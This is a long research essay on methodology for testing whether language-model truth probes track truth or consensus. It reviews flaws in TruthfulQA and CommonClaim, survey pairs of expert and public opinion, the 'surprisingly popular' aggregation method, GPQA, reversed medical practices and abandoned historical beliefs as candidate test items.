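A consensus probe can look like a truth probe when a dataset mixes popular myths with questions most people get right. Suppose most people accept the false answer in 40% of the question pairs and the true answer in the other 60%. A probe that tracks only consensus will then pick the true answer 60% of the time, and a reader who assumes every item is a popular myth will mistake it for a weak truth probe.

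### Current scores and known flaws

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on the multiple-choice version. They averaged about 77% accuracy. Several of the models are small and all ten are at least a year old, so the strongest current systems presumably score higher. The 77% is not comparable with the 58% from 2021, because choosing an answer is a different task from writing one.

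They also searched the web for each item and found 47% of TruthfulQA online, with the question and answer together. The search probably missed some items, since its recall against human checkers was low. The models did no better on the items found online, averaging 76% against 78% on the rest. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so the comparison can't rule out memorisation, but it doesn't support the idea that memorised answers account for today's scores.

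Bad wording seems to matter more. On items that broke two or more rules from a standard guide to writing exam questions, the models averaged 77%, against 93% on the others. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, also read the questions and found so many ambiguous ones that they moved their main experiment to another dataset. They still ran their unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA, but accuracy varied too much between fits to support any conclusion.

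For probing, the most damaging flaw is style. The original multiple-choice format let a small classifier come close to the best scores without seeing the question, by looking for the odd one out and discarding paraphrases. The creators of TruthfulQA responded in 2025 with a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer, for 790 questions. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a logistic regression on six features of the answers in this version:

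- the number of negation words
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- their average length
- the variety of vocabulary

This classifier had no access to the questions or to any language model, yet it labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. Negation helps because the right answer to a question that presupposes a myth tends to begin with "No" or "Nothing".

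Researchers disagree somewhat about how much such shortcuts matter. Balepur and colleagues found that strong models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA items from the choices alone. But the models could usually also guess the question from the choices, and removing those cases left only 6% of items as suspicious. That is reassuring for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't help with probes, which can pick up cues that the model itself doesn't use.

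Namjoo and colleagues partly fix this. They score each pair by how strongly its style follows the general pattern, remove the highest-scoring pair, refit the classifier, and repeat until the AUROC is no higher than 0.53. They then restore any pair that does not push the AUROC over that limit. This leaves 476 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528 for the six features. They acknowledge that richer features might still separate the answers.

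Having a language model write the statements instead does not solve the problem. In HaluEval QA, a dataset with model-written false answers, the same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973, largely because the false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Models can also introduce new errors when they repair flawed items. GPT-5.2 did so in 56% of the TruthfulQA questions that Balepur and colleagues had it rewrite.

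### Probes on TruthfulQA

High probe scores on TruthfulQA are easy to get. *DePass* (2025), a paper on tracing a model's outputs to its internal components, reports that logistic probes trained on one part of the dataset and tested on another often exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate true answers from false ones, but the result doesn't show what that information is. A probe trained on pairs of truths and popular myths could succeed by detecting truth, by detecting what people reject, or by detecting the style that six crude features already capture. TruthfulQA also lists several reference answers to most questions, so unless the split keeps all answers to a question together, the test set will contain near-copies of training examples.

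Namjoo and colleagues tested how well such classifiers transfer. For each of nine models, they trained a logistic regression on frozen representations of the TruthfulQA pairs and tested it on two new sets of 131 pairs. One set covers misconceptions but reverses the usual style, so the false answers contain hedges and negations while the true ones are short, positive assertions. The other has ordinary factual questions with naturally worded answers. The numbers below show how often the classifier picked the true answer from a pair, where guessing gives 0.50.

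| Source of the representations | Reversed style, full training set | Reversed style, cleaned training set | Ordinary facts, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.267 | 0.450 | 0.634 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.641 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.435 | 0.580 | 0.611 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.588 | 0.634 | 0.664 |
| Six style features only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.595 |

After training on full TruthfulQA, five of the nine classifiers did worse than guessing on the reversed-style set. Training on the 476 cleaned pairs raised the scores of eight classifiers, five of them by a statistically significant amount. Much of what the classifiers had learned from full TruthfulQA was evidently style.

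The last column gives scores on ordinary facts, where people accept the true answer. A classifier that had learned from TruthfulQA to pick the answer people reject should do worse than guessing on these questions. None of the nine did. Their scores ranged from 0.534 to 0.679, with a standard error of about 0.04. This is evidence against the classifiers having learned only what people reject, but it is weak evidence that they learned truth, because the six style features reach 0.595 on the same questions without any information about the facts.

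A divergence test would train a probe on plain facts, such as the city statements, and test it on myths, which is the reverse of what these experiments do. TruthfulQA would first need consensus labels, so that the researcher could examine the popular falsehoods separately from the fringe ones. The change from statements to questions and answers also needs its own control. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) studies this change by training probes on simple factual statements and applying them to question answering. A dataset builder can avoid the issue by turning each TruthfulQA answer into a full sentence, but would then have to check several hundred rewrites. Even then, a good score on the popular falsehoods would rule out a probe that follows public opinion, but not one that follows what people have written about the myths.

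### CommonClaim

CommonClaim has the opposite problem to TruthfulQA, since its labels record consensus rather than truth. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* describes generating the dataset's 20,000 sentences by prompting a version of GPT-3 with openings such as "A weird fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:". Two contractors then labelled each sentence by guessing how likely a typical person would be to know that it was true or false.

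Of the final labels, 60% were true by common knowledge, 22% were false by common knowledge and 18% were neither. The two contractors chose the same label for 60.5% of the sentences and contradicted each other outright on 11.7%. According to a footnote, some popular errors ended up among the "true" sentences, including "Camels store water in twin bags called humps", although the humps store fat. The correct sentence "The blue whale is the largest animal to have ever lived on Earth" ended up under "neither" because too few people know it.

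A consensus label of "true" for the camel sentence is right. It becomes an error when someone reads it as a truth label, and this happens regularly. The version in common use has 4,450 sentences, half "true" and half "false". *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* uses it to score both models and probes, and the scores suggest that something is wrong with the labels. With a prompt asking for honest answers, two sizes of Llama 3.1 agreed with the labels of three datasets as follows:

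| Dataset | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain affirmative facts | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| CounterFact | 75.9% | 94.5% |
| CommonClaim | 77.0% | 78.2% |

The larger model gets far more of the obscure facts in CounterFact right, but its answers match CommonClaim's labels barely more often than the smaller model's do. If missing knowledge explained the mismatches, the larger model should have improved on both datasets. More likely, many of the labels are wrong or belong to claims with no clear answer. For instance, "Bananas are believed to be one of the oldest fruits in the world" is labeled true, but it's hard to say what would make it false.

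Laurito and colleagues replaced TruthfulQA with CommonClaim, which they describe as full of deliberate traps based on common misconceptions, though that description fits TruthfulQA much better. They trained probes without labels on Mistral-7B's activations and compared the output with the CommonClaim labels. One of their methods agreed with 66% of the labels when the prompt was plain, and with 79% when the prompt described a Professor Smith who interprets each claim literally and does not fall for "any common myths".

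The experiment shows only that warning against myths in the prompt made the probe agree better with common knowledge, because the labels record common knowledge rather than truth. Common knowledge is presumably right about the great majority of these sentences, so the probe may have become more truthful as well, but the data don't show whether it did.

CommonClaim could help separate truth from consensus if researchers looked up the sentences on which both contractors agreed and added a second label for whether each is actually true. Sentences labelled "true by common knowledge" that turn out to be false would be candidates for popular falsehoods, and those labelled false that turn out to be true would be candidates for surprising truths. When ChatGPT labelled the same 20,000 sentences, 6% were true according to the contractors but false according to ChatGPT, and 5% were the reverse. Researchers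 could start with these more than 2,000 sentences, although many will be vague or mislabelled, and a survey would have to confirm the rest.

### The truthy-answer test

The experiment closest to a proper divergence test uses prompts instead of probes. Wen and colleagues show a model obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan," each followed by the right answer. They then ask about a claim that sounds true but is false, or the reverse. The model should get it right if it has learned to judge whether claims are true, and wrong if it has learned to judge whether they sound true.

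The test has two parts:

| | Surprising truths | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 287 | 277 |
| Solved examples in each prompt | 8 | 100 |
| Sample item | "Silver is a better conductor of electricity than copper." | "Frogs are reptiles." |
| Right answer | True | False |

Wen and colleagues score each item by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" and averaging over four random choices of the solved examples. They tested checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout the initial training of the open model OLMo3, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and repeated the test on another open model, Apertus.

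Accuracy jumped up and down between training checkpoints, and Wen and colleagues conclude that training does not steadily improve a model's ability to tell truth from "truthiness". They publish these results as curves without a table of scores. The sharpest swing they give exact figures for is on a different test in the same suite, which checks whether a model does subtraction or just continues a run of answers that go up by one. On that test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

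The jumps are unlikely to be noise. With almost 300 items, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 3 percentage points. The same models were stable on ordinary benchmarks, and the jumps remained when Wen and colleagues plotted the difference in probability instead of right and wrong answers. One further training step left the probabilities in their suite practically unchanged, so the behaviour at each checkpoint is not highly sensitive to small updates.

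A shift in answering habits could still explain some of it. The right answer is "True" for every surprising truth and "False" for every misconception, so a checkpoint biased towards "False" will do worse on the surprising truths and better on the misconceptions, even if its ability to tell true from false hasn't changed. Averaging the two accuracies would cancel this bias, but the two parts use very different numbers of solved examples, so the average would be hard to interpret. Using the same prompts for both would help.

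The test also separates truth from plausibility, which isn't quite the same as consensus. Most people have probably never wondered whether silver conducts better than copper. They may find copper the more natural answer because wires are made of it, but that is a guess about what sounds right to them rather than a measurement of what they believe.

Most importantly, the test measures only behaviour. A probe might still recover the truth from the activations of a checkpoint that answers by plausibility, as it could with the deception-trained models described earlier. This can be tested, because OLMo3's developers release its checkpoints and all its training data. A researcher could fit a probe to the obvious claims at each checkpoint and test it on the 564 others. If the probe's accuracy jumped at the same time as the accuracy of the model's answers, the result of a divergence test on the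 finished model alone would depend partly on when training stopped. If the probe's accuracy held steady while the answers jumped, that would be good evidence that the activations encode something closer to truth than the outputs do.

### Myths that the training text debunks

The most serious weakness of misconceptions as test material is that people often debunk them in writing. A famous myth has its own debunking articles, list entries and quiz questions, so most of what a model reads about it may be correct even if most people believe it. For example, "Bats are blind" could be both false and rejected in most of the training text that discusses it. A probe that follows written consensus and a probe that follows truth would then both give it a low score.

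This worry has some theoretical support. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the notion of truth that earlier studies found in language models as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". If a probe detects this consistency, it will classify well-debunked myths correctly but fail on myths that the training data repeats more often than it debunks.

Three invented myths show which items are informative. The third column counts only passages that take a side.

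| Myth | Adults who believe it | Training passages that endorse it | Probes that would score it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | Public opinion |
| B | 60% | 70% | Public opinion and written consensus |
| C | 20% | 70% | Written consensus |

A truth probe should give all three myths a low score. A low score on myth A shows that the probe doesn't follow public opinion, which is useful because a model can learn about public opinion from debunking articles too ("many people think that ..."). But only myths like B and C can distinguish truth from written consensus. A test made up of famous misconceptions may consist mostly of myths like A, so a good result may show little more than that the probe doesn't follow public opinion.

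With myths like B and C, where perhaps 70% of the passages on a subject are wrong, the model may have learned the error, in which case its activations won't contain the truth for a probe to find. The useful items are those the model gets right even though most of its sources are wrong, perhaps because the correct minority is more reliable or because the answer follows from other things the model has learned. It is unknown how many such items exist. With OLMo3's public training data, a researcher could estimate the third column and report the probe's AUROC separately for myths that most passages support and myths that most passages contradict.

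Less famous errors are a sensible compromise. The belief that a day is always shorter than a year has probably been debunked less often than the belief that bats are blind. Sturgeon and colleagues, who use beliefs from past eras, point out that a probe trained on plain facts may respond to some other property when tested on plausible falsehoods. That risk applies here too. Matching the cells on text likelihood reduces it but doesn't control for debunking, since a myth and its correction can be equally likely as sentences.

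### The choice of items

Choosing questions because one model fails them distorts later comparisons. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher deletes the 600 questions that the first model gets right, that model scores 0% on the remaining 400, while the second still scores 60%. The filter for TruthfulQA was milder, since it removed only questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, and 380 questions never went through it. It still biases the comparison against GPT-3, which may account for some of the gap between GPT-3 and later models. The filter also favours facts that models of that period had not learned, and even a perfect truth probe would score near 0.50 on those.

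It is better to keep both the statements that the model under study answers correctly and those it gets wrong, label the two groups, and compare the probe's results on them. Keeping only the correctly answered statements guarantees that the model has the relevant information, but it also makes truth coincide with the model's own answer on every item. A probe that only predicts the model's answer would then get a perfect score.

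## What do disagreements between experts and the public add?

Lists of misconceptions seldom include figures on how many people believe each one. Some surveys provide these figures by asking a sample of the public and a group of experts about the same statement. When most of the public agrees and most experts disagree, or the reverse, the survey gives a dataset builder a measured consensus for a named population and a provisional truth label from the experts.

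### Survey pairs

Simons and Chabris (2011), in *What People Believe about How Memory Works*, put six statements about memory to a sample weighted to represent 1,500 US adults. They also put them to 16 professors with more than ten years of memory research behind them. Pew Research Center (2015) asked US adults and scientists from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) about the same science-related issues. Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, compared a panel of 41 leading US economists with about 1,000 households on 19 policy questions. Six of the widest gaps are:

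| Statement, in brief | Experts who agree | US public who agree |
|---|---|---|
| People with amnesia typically cannot recall their own name | 0% | 83% |
| Human memory works like a video camera | 0% | 63% |
| Genetically modified (GM) foods are generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% |
| Foods grown with pesticides are generally safe to eat | 68% | 28% |
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 93% | 23% |
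| "Buy American" policies help manufacturing employment | 11% | 76% |

A statement qualifies only if most experts and most of the public are on opposite sides, however wide the gap between them. Pew Research Center found a 33-point gap on human evolution, but 65% of the public accepted it, so the two majorities agree. Of the 13 issues Pew compared, only GM food and pesticides were questions of fact with opposite majorities. Four of Simons and Chabris's six statements qualify. On a fifth, that a memory never changes once formed, the public split 48% to 49%. The sixth, about whether one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict, is a matter of opinion about the law.

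The majority view can also depend on who is surveyed. Among people with an opinion, 78% of those who had not attended college accepted the video camera statement, but only 47% of those who had been to graduate school did. People who write language models' training text probably have more schooling than average, so the majority view in a telephone survey may not be the majority view in the training data. The wording of the question also affects the result. In a later Pew survey that asked whether GM foods are worse for health than other foods, only 39% said yes, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2016).

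Simons and Chabris worded every item to be false, so their survey supplies popular falsehoods but no truths that most people don't believe. It may also overstate belief, since some people agree with whatever a pollster reads out. Research on eyewitnesses has produced a few candidates for such truths. According to *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*, only about a third of laypeople believed that moderate stress could improve memory compared with low stress, in contrast to the experts.

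Another candidate is the statement that eyewitnesses sometimes mistake someone they saw in a different setting for the culprit. *Evaluating witness testimony* cites a survey in which 81% of experts but only 30% of 111 laypeople agreed. It also cites an analysis of 23 surveys in which 63% of laypeople agreed, which would make this a truth that most laypeople believe. A single small survey is therefore a poor basis for assigning a statement to a cell.

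### Expert opinion as the truth label

Suppose a researcher uses the expert majority as the truth label and a probe classifies every statement in the table correctly. The probe evidently doesn't track US public opinion. But these surveys can't rule out that it tracks "accepted by the scientific community", one of the rival properties Levinstein and Herrmann list, because truth and expert opinion coincide on every item.

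Checking the labels against the underlying research makes them more reliable but doesn't solve this problem. Experiments on memory distortion show that the video camera statement is false, but memory researchers know about those experiments, so their opinion still matches the label. To separate truth from expert opinion, a dataset needs statements that experts get wrong.

The choice of experts also affects the label. In *Beliefs About Children's Memory and Child Investigative Interviewing Practices*, 84% of Dutch child protection professionals agreed that people often repress traumatic memories, a belief that runs counter to current memory research. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* reports that 29% of the public agreed that people accurately store memories from the first year of life and can retrieve them, compared with 39% of therapists who use EMDR, a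 trauma treatment based on eye movements. A dataset that counted these therapists as memory experts would be less accurate on this item than one that polled the public. Simons and Chabris avoided this problem by deciding in advance to count as experts only professors who had done memory research for more than ten years.

### Values, politics and vocabulary

Experts and the public sometimes disagree because they understand the same sentence differently. Sapienza and Zingales found evidence of this in responses to questions about the 2009 stimulus. Among economists, 92% agreed that it had lowered unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, 46% and 43% agreed. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that economists answered each question literally, while the public answered a broader one about whether the stimulus was worthwhile.

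The carbon tax item has a similar weakness. When the survey told people that nearly all economic experts preferred the tax, support rose only from 23% to 26%. People who favoured car standards then heard a hypothetical promise that the government would offset the cost by cutting their other taxes. Only 17% changed their minds, and 51% of the rest said they didn't trust the government to do it. Many respondents were apparently rejecting the economists' unstated assumption. If so, they don't disbelieve the statement the economists accept, and "true but disbelieved" is the wrong label for it.

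A practical rule is to drop any statement that two people could dispute while agreeing on all the facts. This removes Pew's questions about nuclear power and animal research but clearly keeps the amnesia statement. The food items are somewhat doubtful, because "safe" depends on how much risk a person tolerates.

Leaving out "no opinion" answers can make a minority view look like a majority view. Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* compares the same panel of economists with 100 members of the public. Among those with an opinion, 7% of economists and 80% of the public agreed that a law against price gouging (charging excessive prices during a market shock) would serve the US economy well. But only 40% of the public had an opinion, so only 32% of all the members of the public surveyed agreed.

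Political leaning could also explain a probe's score, since a model's activations may encode whether a statement sounds left-wing or right-wing. When Sapienza and Zingales restricted the public sample to Democrats who trusted markets about as much as the economists did, the average gap fell only from 35 to 30 percentage points, so politics explains little of the disagreement overall. Individual items can still lean heavily to one side, but a builder can balance them because experts don't always lean the same way. In the newer survey, experts were more pro-market than the public on price gouging, but more likely to think a ban on junk food advertising would reduce child obesity.

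Technical vocabulary is easier to control. Sapienza and Zingales gave the public simplified versions of the economists' questions, and the public's version of the school voucher statement is less than half as long. If a builder takes true statements from expert sources and false ones from popular sources, a probe can succeed by detecting jargon. Using the public's wording for every statement prevents this. Simons and Chabris wrote their statements at the reading level of a twelve- or thirteen-year-old and gave experts the same text.

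### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Few topics have surveys of both experts and the public. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way, without recruiting experts, to find questions the majority gets wrong. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how other people will answer it. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it comes second.

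The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, presumably because they know it is a large, historic city in that state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect many others to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a high share of yes votes, and "no" gets a larger share than they predicted.

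Prelec and colleagues use an idealised model to show why votes alone are not enough. Suppose two thirds of respondents say yes. If Philadelphia really were the capital, 20 out of 21 would. Respondents know both of these figures but don't know which situation they are in. Someone who votes yes is two-thirds confident, and so predicts a yes share of

(2/3 × 20/21) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 6/7.

A no voter is five-sixths confident in "no" and predicts 5/7 by the same reasoning. The model gives the question about Columbia, South Carolina, which really is the state capital, identical votes and confidence levels but different predictions:

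| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Share predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Share predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Votes and confidence levels alone do not distinguish these questions, but the predictions show that the majority is wrong about Philadelphia and right about Columbia.

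In tests on 490 items, which also included skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge questions. These are relative reductions, so if majority voting got ten capitals wrong, the method would still get about five wrong.

The surprisingly popular method makes too many errors to supply truth labels, but it can still help a researcher find statements where truth and consensus diverge. A survey of several hundred claims would give the majority's answer to each, which is the consensus label. The researcher would then use a reference work to find the truth label for each claim on which the surprisingly popular answer differs from the majority's, because the majority is most likely to be wrong about those claims.

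The capital-city questions also make good probe material. They closely resemble Marks and Tegmark's city statements, and one template fills all four cells without using "not":

| | Most people believe it | Most people disbelieve it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Columbia is the capital of South Carolina." | "Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania." |
| False | "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania." | "Greenville is the capital of South Carolina." |

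The survey covered only the statements in the left column, but anyone who believes them and knows that a state has one capital must reject those on the right. Philadelphia is far more famous than Harrisburg, so the set also needs statements where the famous city is the right answer, such as "Philadelphia is the largest city in Pennsylvania". A probe that scores well on the whole set can't be tracking public opinion or the association between a city and its state. As with famous myths, it could still be tracking written consensus, because almost everything written about Pennsylvania's capital gives the correct city.

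The general knowledge study comes close to a finished four-cell dataset. Prelec and colleagues chose 80 true-or-false statements from a quiz site, using pilot surveys to balance truth against popularity. The pilot majority got 20 of the 40 true statements right and 19 wrong, and 19 of the 40 false statements right and 20 wrong, with one tie in each group. For example, only 30% of respondents knew that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique. On the 39 statements the majority got wrong, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.09, so the set would work better as a template for a larger one than as a test by itself.

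### When the method fails

Prelec and colleagues prove that the method selects the best answer given the available evidence, but the proof assumes an unlimited number of ideal respondents. If everyone's evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer can be wrong too, so the method can't find errors that nobody in the sample has noticed.

It also needs informative predictions. People who have no idea how others will answer tend to predict an even split, which moves the result back towards the majority's answer. Average predictions were between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items in the general knowledge study, compared with 22% in the other studies. This probably explains much of the weaker result.

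Small samples are a problem when an answer would get a similar share of the vote whether it was right or wrong. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes a case in which 80% of people would vote for answer A if it were right and 70% if it were wrong. Suppose A is wrong, and both answers seemed equally likely at the outset. Respondents would then predict, on average, a vote of about 75% for A, only five points above the expected vote. With 39 respondents, the number in the general knowledge study, the actual vote would exceed the prediction by chance about 22% of the time, and the method would then choose the wrong answer. Making the five-point gap twice the standard error of the vote would take roughly 340 respondents.

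Fringe beliefs could cause a different kind of error. If 5% of people believe the Moon landings were faked, but people predict on average that only 3% do, then "faked" is the surprisingly popular answer. Ideal respondents would not produce this error, but real ones may underestimate how many people hold an eccentric view. Looking up the truth before assigning a label catches such cases.

### GPQA

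Question sets that score experts and non-experts separately seem a convenient source of more probe questions. The best known is GPQA, which contains 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, despite having web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. The 198 "Diamond" questions are those that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

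Current models do better than either group. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026), and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Saturation makes GPQA less useful for ranking models but more useful for probing, because probing requires a model that has the answer.

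The non-experts' errors are not a consensus. Random guessing gives 25%, so a score of 34% suggests that people mostly didn't know. If the other 66% of answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, each would get 22%, and the right answer would still be the most popular. The Diamond rule cannot identify a popular wrong answer either, because it relies on only three non-experts per question. Even if all three picked a wrong option at random, at least two would pick the same one 78% of the time.

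GPQA is therefore better suited to testing whether a probe works where the public has no opinion. A builder could turn each question into two statements, one with the right option and one with a wrong option. A probe that relied on public opinion should score near 0.50 on them. A good score could still come from tracking expert opinion, because the Diamond questions were chosen to be ones that experts get right.

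The high scores also depend on the model reasoning before it answers. The leading model in Vals AI's results used an average of 7,690 tokens per test, whereas a probe usually reads the activations at the end of a single statement, before the model has done that reasoning. Outside researchers need a model with public weights, and some of those score far lower, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 78.5% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at 50%. A low probe score on GPQA could just mean that the model hasn't computed the answer yet.

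### Reversed medical practices

Medicine offers cases in which expert advice was wrong and a trial later exposed the error. A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or less intensive one. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 of them. They searched 7,036 articles in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017, then narrowed them down:

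- 3,017 articles reported randomised trials of a medical practice.
- 1,373 of these tested new practices, which cannot be reversals.
- 1,229 tested established practices and had positive or inconclusive results.
- The remaining 415 were tentative reversals, and systematic reviews (studies that pool the evidence on a question) contradicted 19 of them.

For example, national guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. In a trial with more than 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events were also more common with the stockings (5% against 1%). The trial therefore contradicted the claim "Compression stockings prevent leg clots after a stroke", which the guidelines had endorsed.

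These cases are stronger than the survey pairs because their truth labels come from trials instead of votes, and the trials contradicted expert advice. Some of the labels are still uncertain. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 28%, while the other 20% had no systematic review. Physicians from several backgrounds checked the list, but other researchers might classify some trials differently, as the journal eLife notes in its summary of the work.

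A trial that finds no significant benefit doesn't always show that there is none. One reversal on the list concerns annual mammograms for women in their forties. Breast cancer deaths were 17% lower in the screened group, with a margin of error from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. Labeling "this screening saves lives" as false would go well beyond that evidence. The 209 reversals that systematic reviews confirmed are a safer place to start, but a dataset builder should still read each one.

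Nobody polled doctors about most of these practices, so guidelines have to stand in for an expert majority. Reversals also supply mainly believed falsehoods, since nearly all of them involve treatments that were thought to work but don't. Established practices that trials confirmed can supply believed truths. Surprising truths are harder to find, but some trials found that the simpler option was better. In one, people on a weight-loss programme lost 5.9 kg over two years without a wearable activity tracker and 3.5 kg with one. Swapping "with" and "without" turns the true comparison into a false one. But that result comes from a single trial of 470 people, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no systematic review that tested it.

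The main difficulty is timing. Once doctors accept a trial's result, expert opinion matches the truth again, and a model trained on recent text has been trained on the correction too. The stockings statement then separates truth from what experts used to think, but not from what they think now. As with popular myths, the most useful reversals are those where most of the training text is still wrong, perhaps because it contains decades of older advice and far fewer reports of the trial. A model trained only on text from before the trial would have learned the error without the correction, but it may also have learned nothing from which a probe could recover the truth.

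## Can beliefs that were once standard and later abandoned be used?

Trials overturn medical advice one practice at a time, but scientists have also abandoned beliefs held across a whole field. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and most geologists in 1930 thought continents did not move. A dataset builder can use beliefs like these as examples of falsehoods that nearly every informed person once accepted.

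A researcher can give abandoned beliefs to a present-day model and check whether a truth probe scores them higher than other falsehoods, as Sturgeon and colleagues did. Another option is to give the same sentence to two models, one trained on old text and one on modern text, so that the consensus differs between the models while the truth stays the same. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have made this comparison with a truth probe, although suitable models now exist.

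### Old beliefs in a present-day model

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model that plays a historical character changes what it internally treats as true. They used 15 main characters: ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five generic types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. Their statements fall into eight categories, and the first four form a four-cell design. Six categories are specific to a character, and all the characters share the other two.

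| Category | True today? | Accepted in the era? | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | Facts accepted then and now |
| Era-believed | No | Yes | Superseded theories, such as the aether for Darwin |
| Era-disbelieved | Yes | No | Truths the era rejected, such as germ theory before the 1850s |
| Era-false | No | No | Errors that people of the era would have recognised |
| Modern-true | Yes | No, or unknown | Facts from after the era |
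| Modern-false | No | No, or unknown | False claims about the modern world |
| Egregiously false | No | No | Trivial falsehoods (shared) |
| Time-independent | Yes | Yes | Simple facts true in every era (shared) |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both are false today, so only their acceptance in the character's era differs.

Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their truth probes to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, using Marks and Tegmark's plain statements. On average, the probe gave era-true statements +0.41, era-false statements −0.97 and era-believed statements −1.10. The era-believed statements thus scored slightly lower than falsehoods that nobody in the era accepted, whereas a probe that tracked the opinions of Darwin's contemporaries would have scored them about as high as the era-true ones. The result doesn't depend on the choice of layer, because the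 two groups of falsehoods have nearly the same average score throughout both models when the model isn't playing a character.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a second probe to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones. It was 95.2% accurate, so the activations do contain something that separates the two groups. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. They conclude that era endorsement and truth are distinct properties inside the model.

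The cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Perpendicular weights also don't guarantee unrelated scores. For two probes with weights *w* and *v*,

covariance of their scores = *w*ᵀ Σ *v*,

where Σ is the table of covariances between activations. If activations vary together, this can be well above zero even when *w* · *v* = 0. The average scores answer the question more directly.

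It's also unclear what the probe with 95.2% accuracy detects. The instructions for the era-believed statements specified superseded theories and mistaken medical beliefs, while those for the era-false statements specified a mix that included made-up historical events. A probe could score well by distinguishing theories from events. A wording-only classifier, like the ones in *How High Is 0.6?*, would show how much of the accuracy comes from these differences.

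The results for truths that the era rejected are less informative. These truths scored 0.24 lower than era-true statements, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15) and had the same sign for only nine of the 15 characters. Sturgeon and colleagues note that they couldn't match the topics of the two groups. They also trained the probes on bare text but tested them on statements in a chat format. On plain facts in that format, the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance around layers 24 to 30. The comparison used layer 30, so we can conclude little from the lack of a clear difference.

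### Past consensus and present consensus

These scores are good evidence that the probe doesn't track what people believed in the character's era, but they provide no evidence about whether it tracks present-day consensus, because hardly anyone who has an opinion on the aether today believes in it. When the reference population is modern physicists, truth and consensus agree that "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, so a probe that followed their opinion would also give it a low score. The instructions for writing the era-believed statements define them as false "by modern scientific/historical consensus", so the truth label matches modern expert opinion by construction.

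Some old errors survive as popular misconceptions, and a survey could identify which of the 1,800 era-believed statements many people still believe. Sturgeon and colleagues have published their data, so building a test of present-day public opinion this way would take fairly little work.

Like famous myths, old theories are also flawed test items because modern texts mostly describe them as mistakes. A low score for the aether may therefore reflect the label "discarded theory" rather than the theory's falsehood. It would be better to use errors that appear in dozens of old textbooks but that no modern author has refuted.

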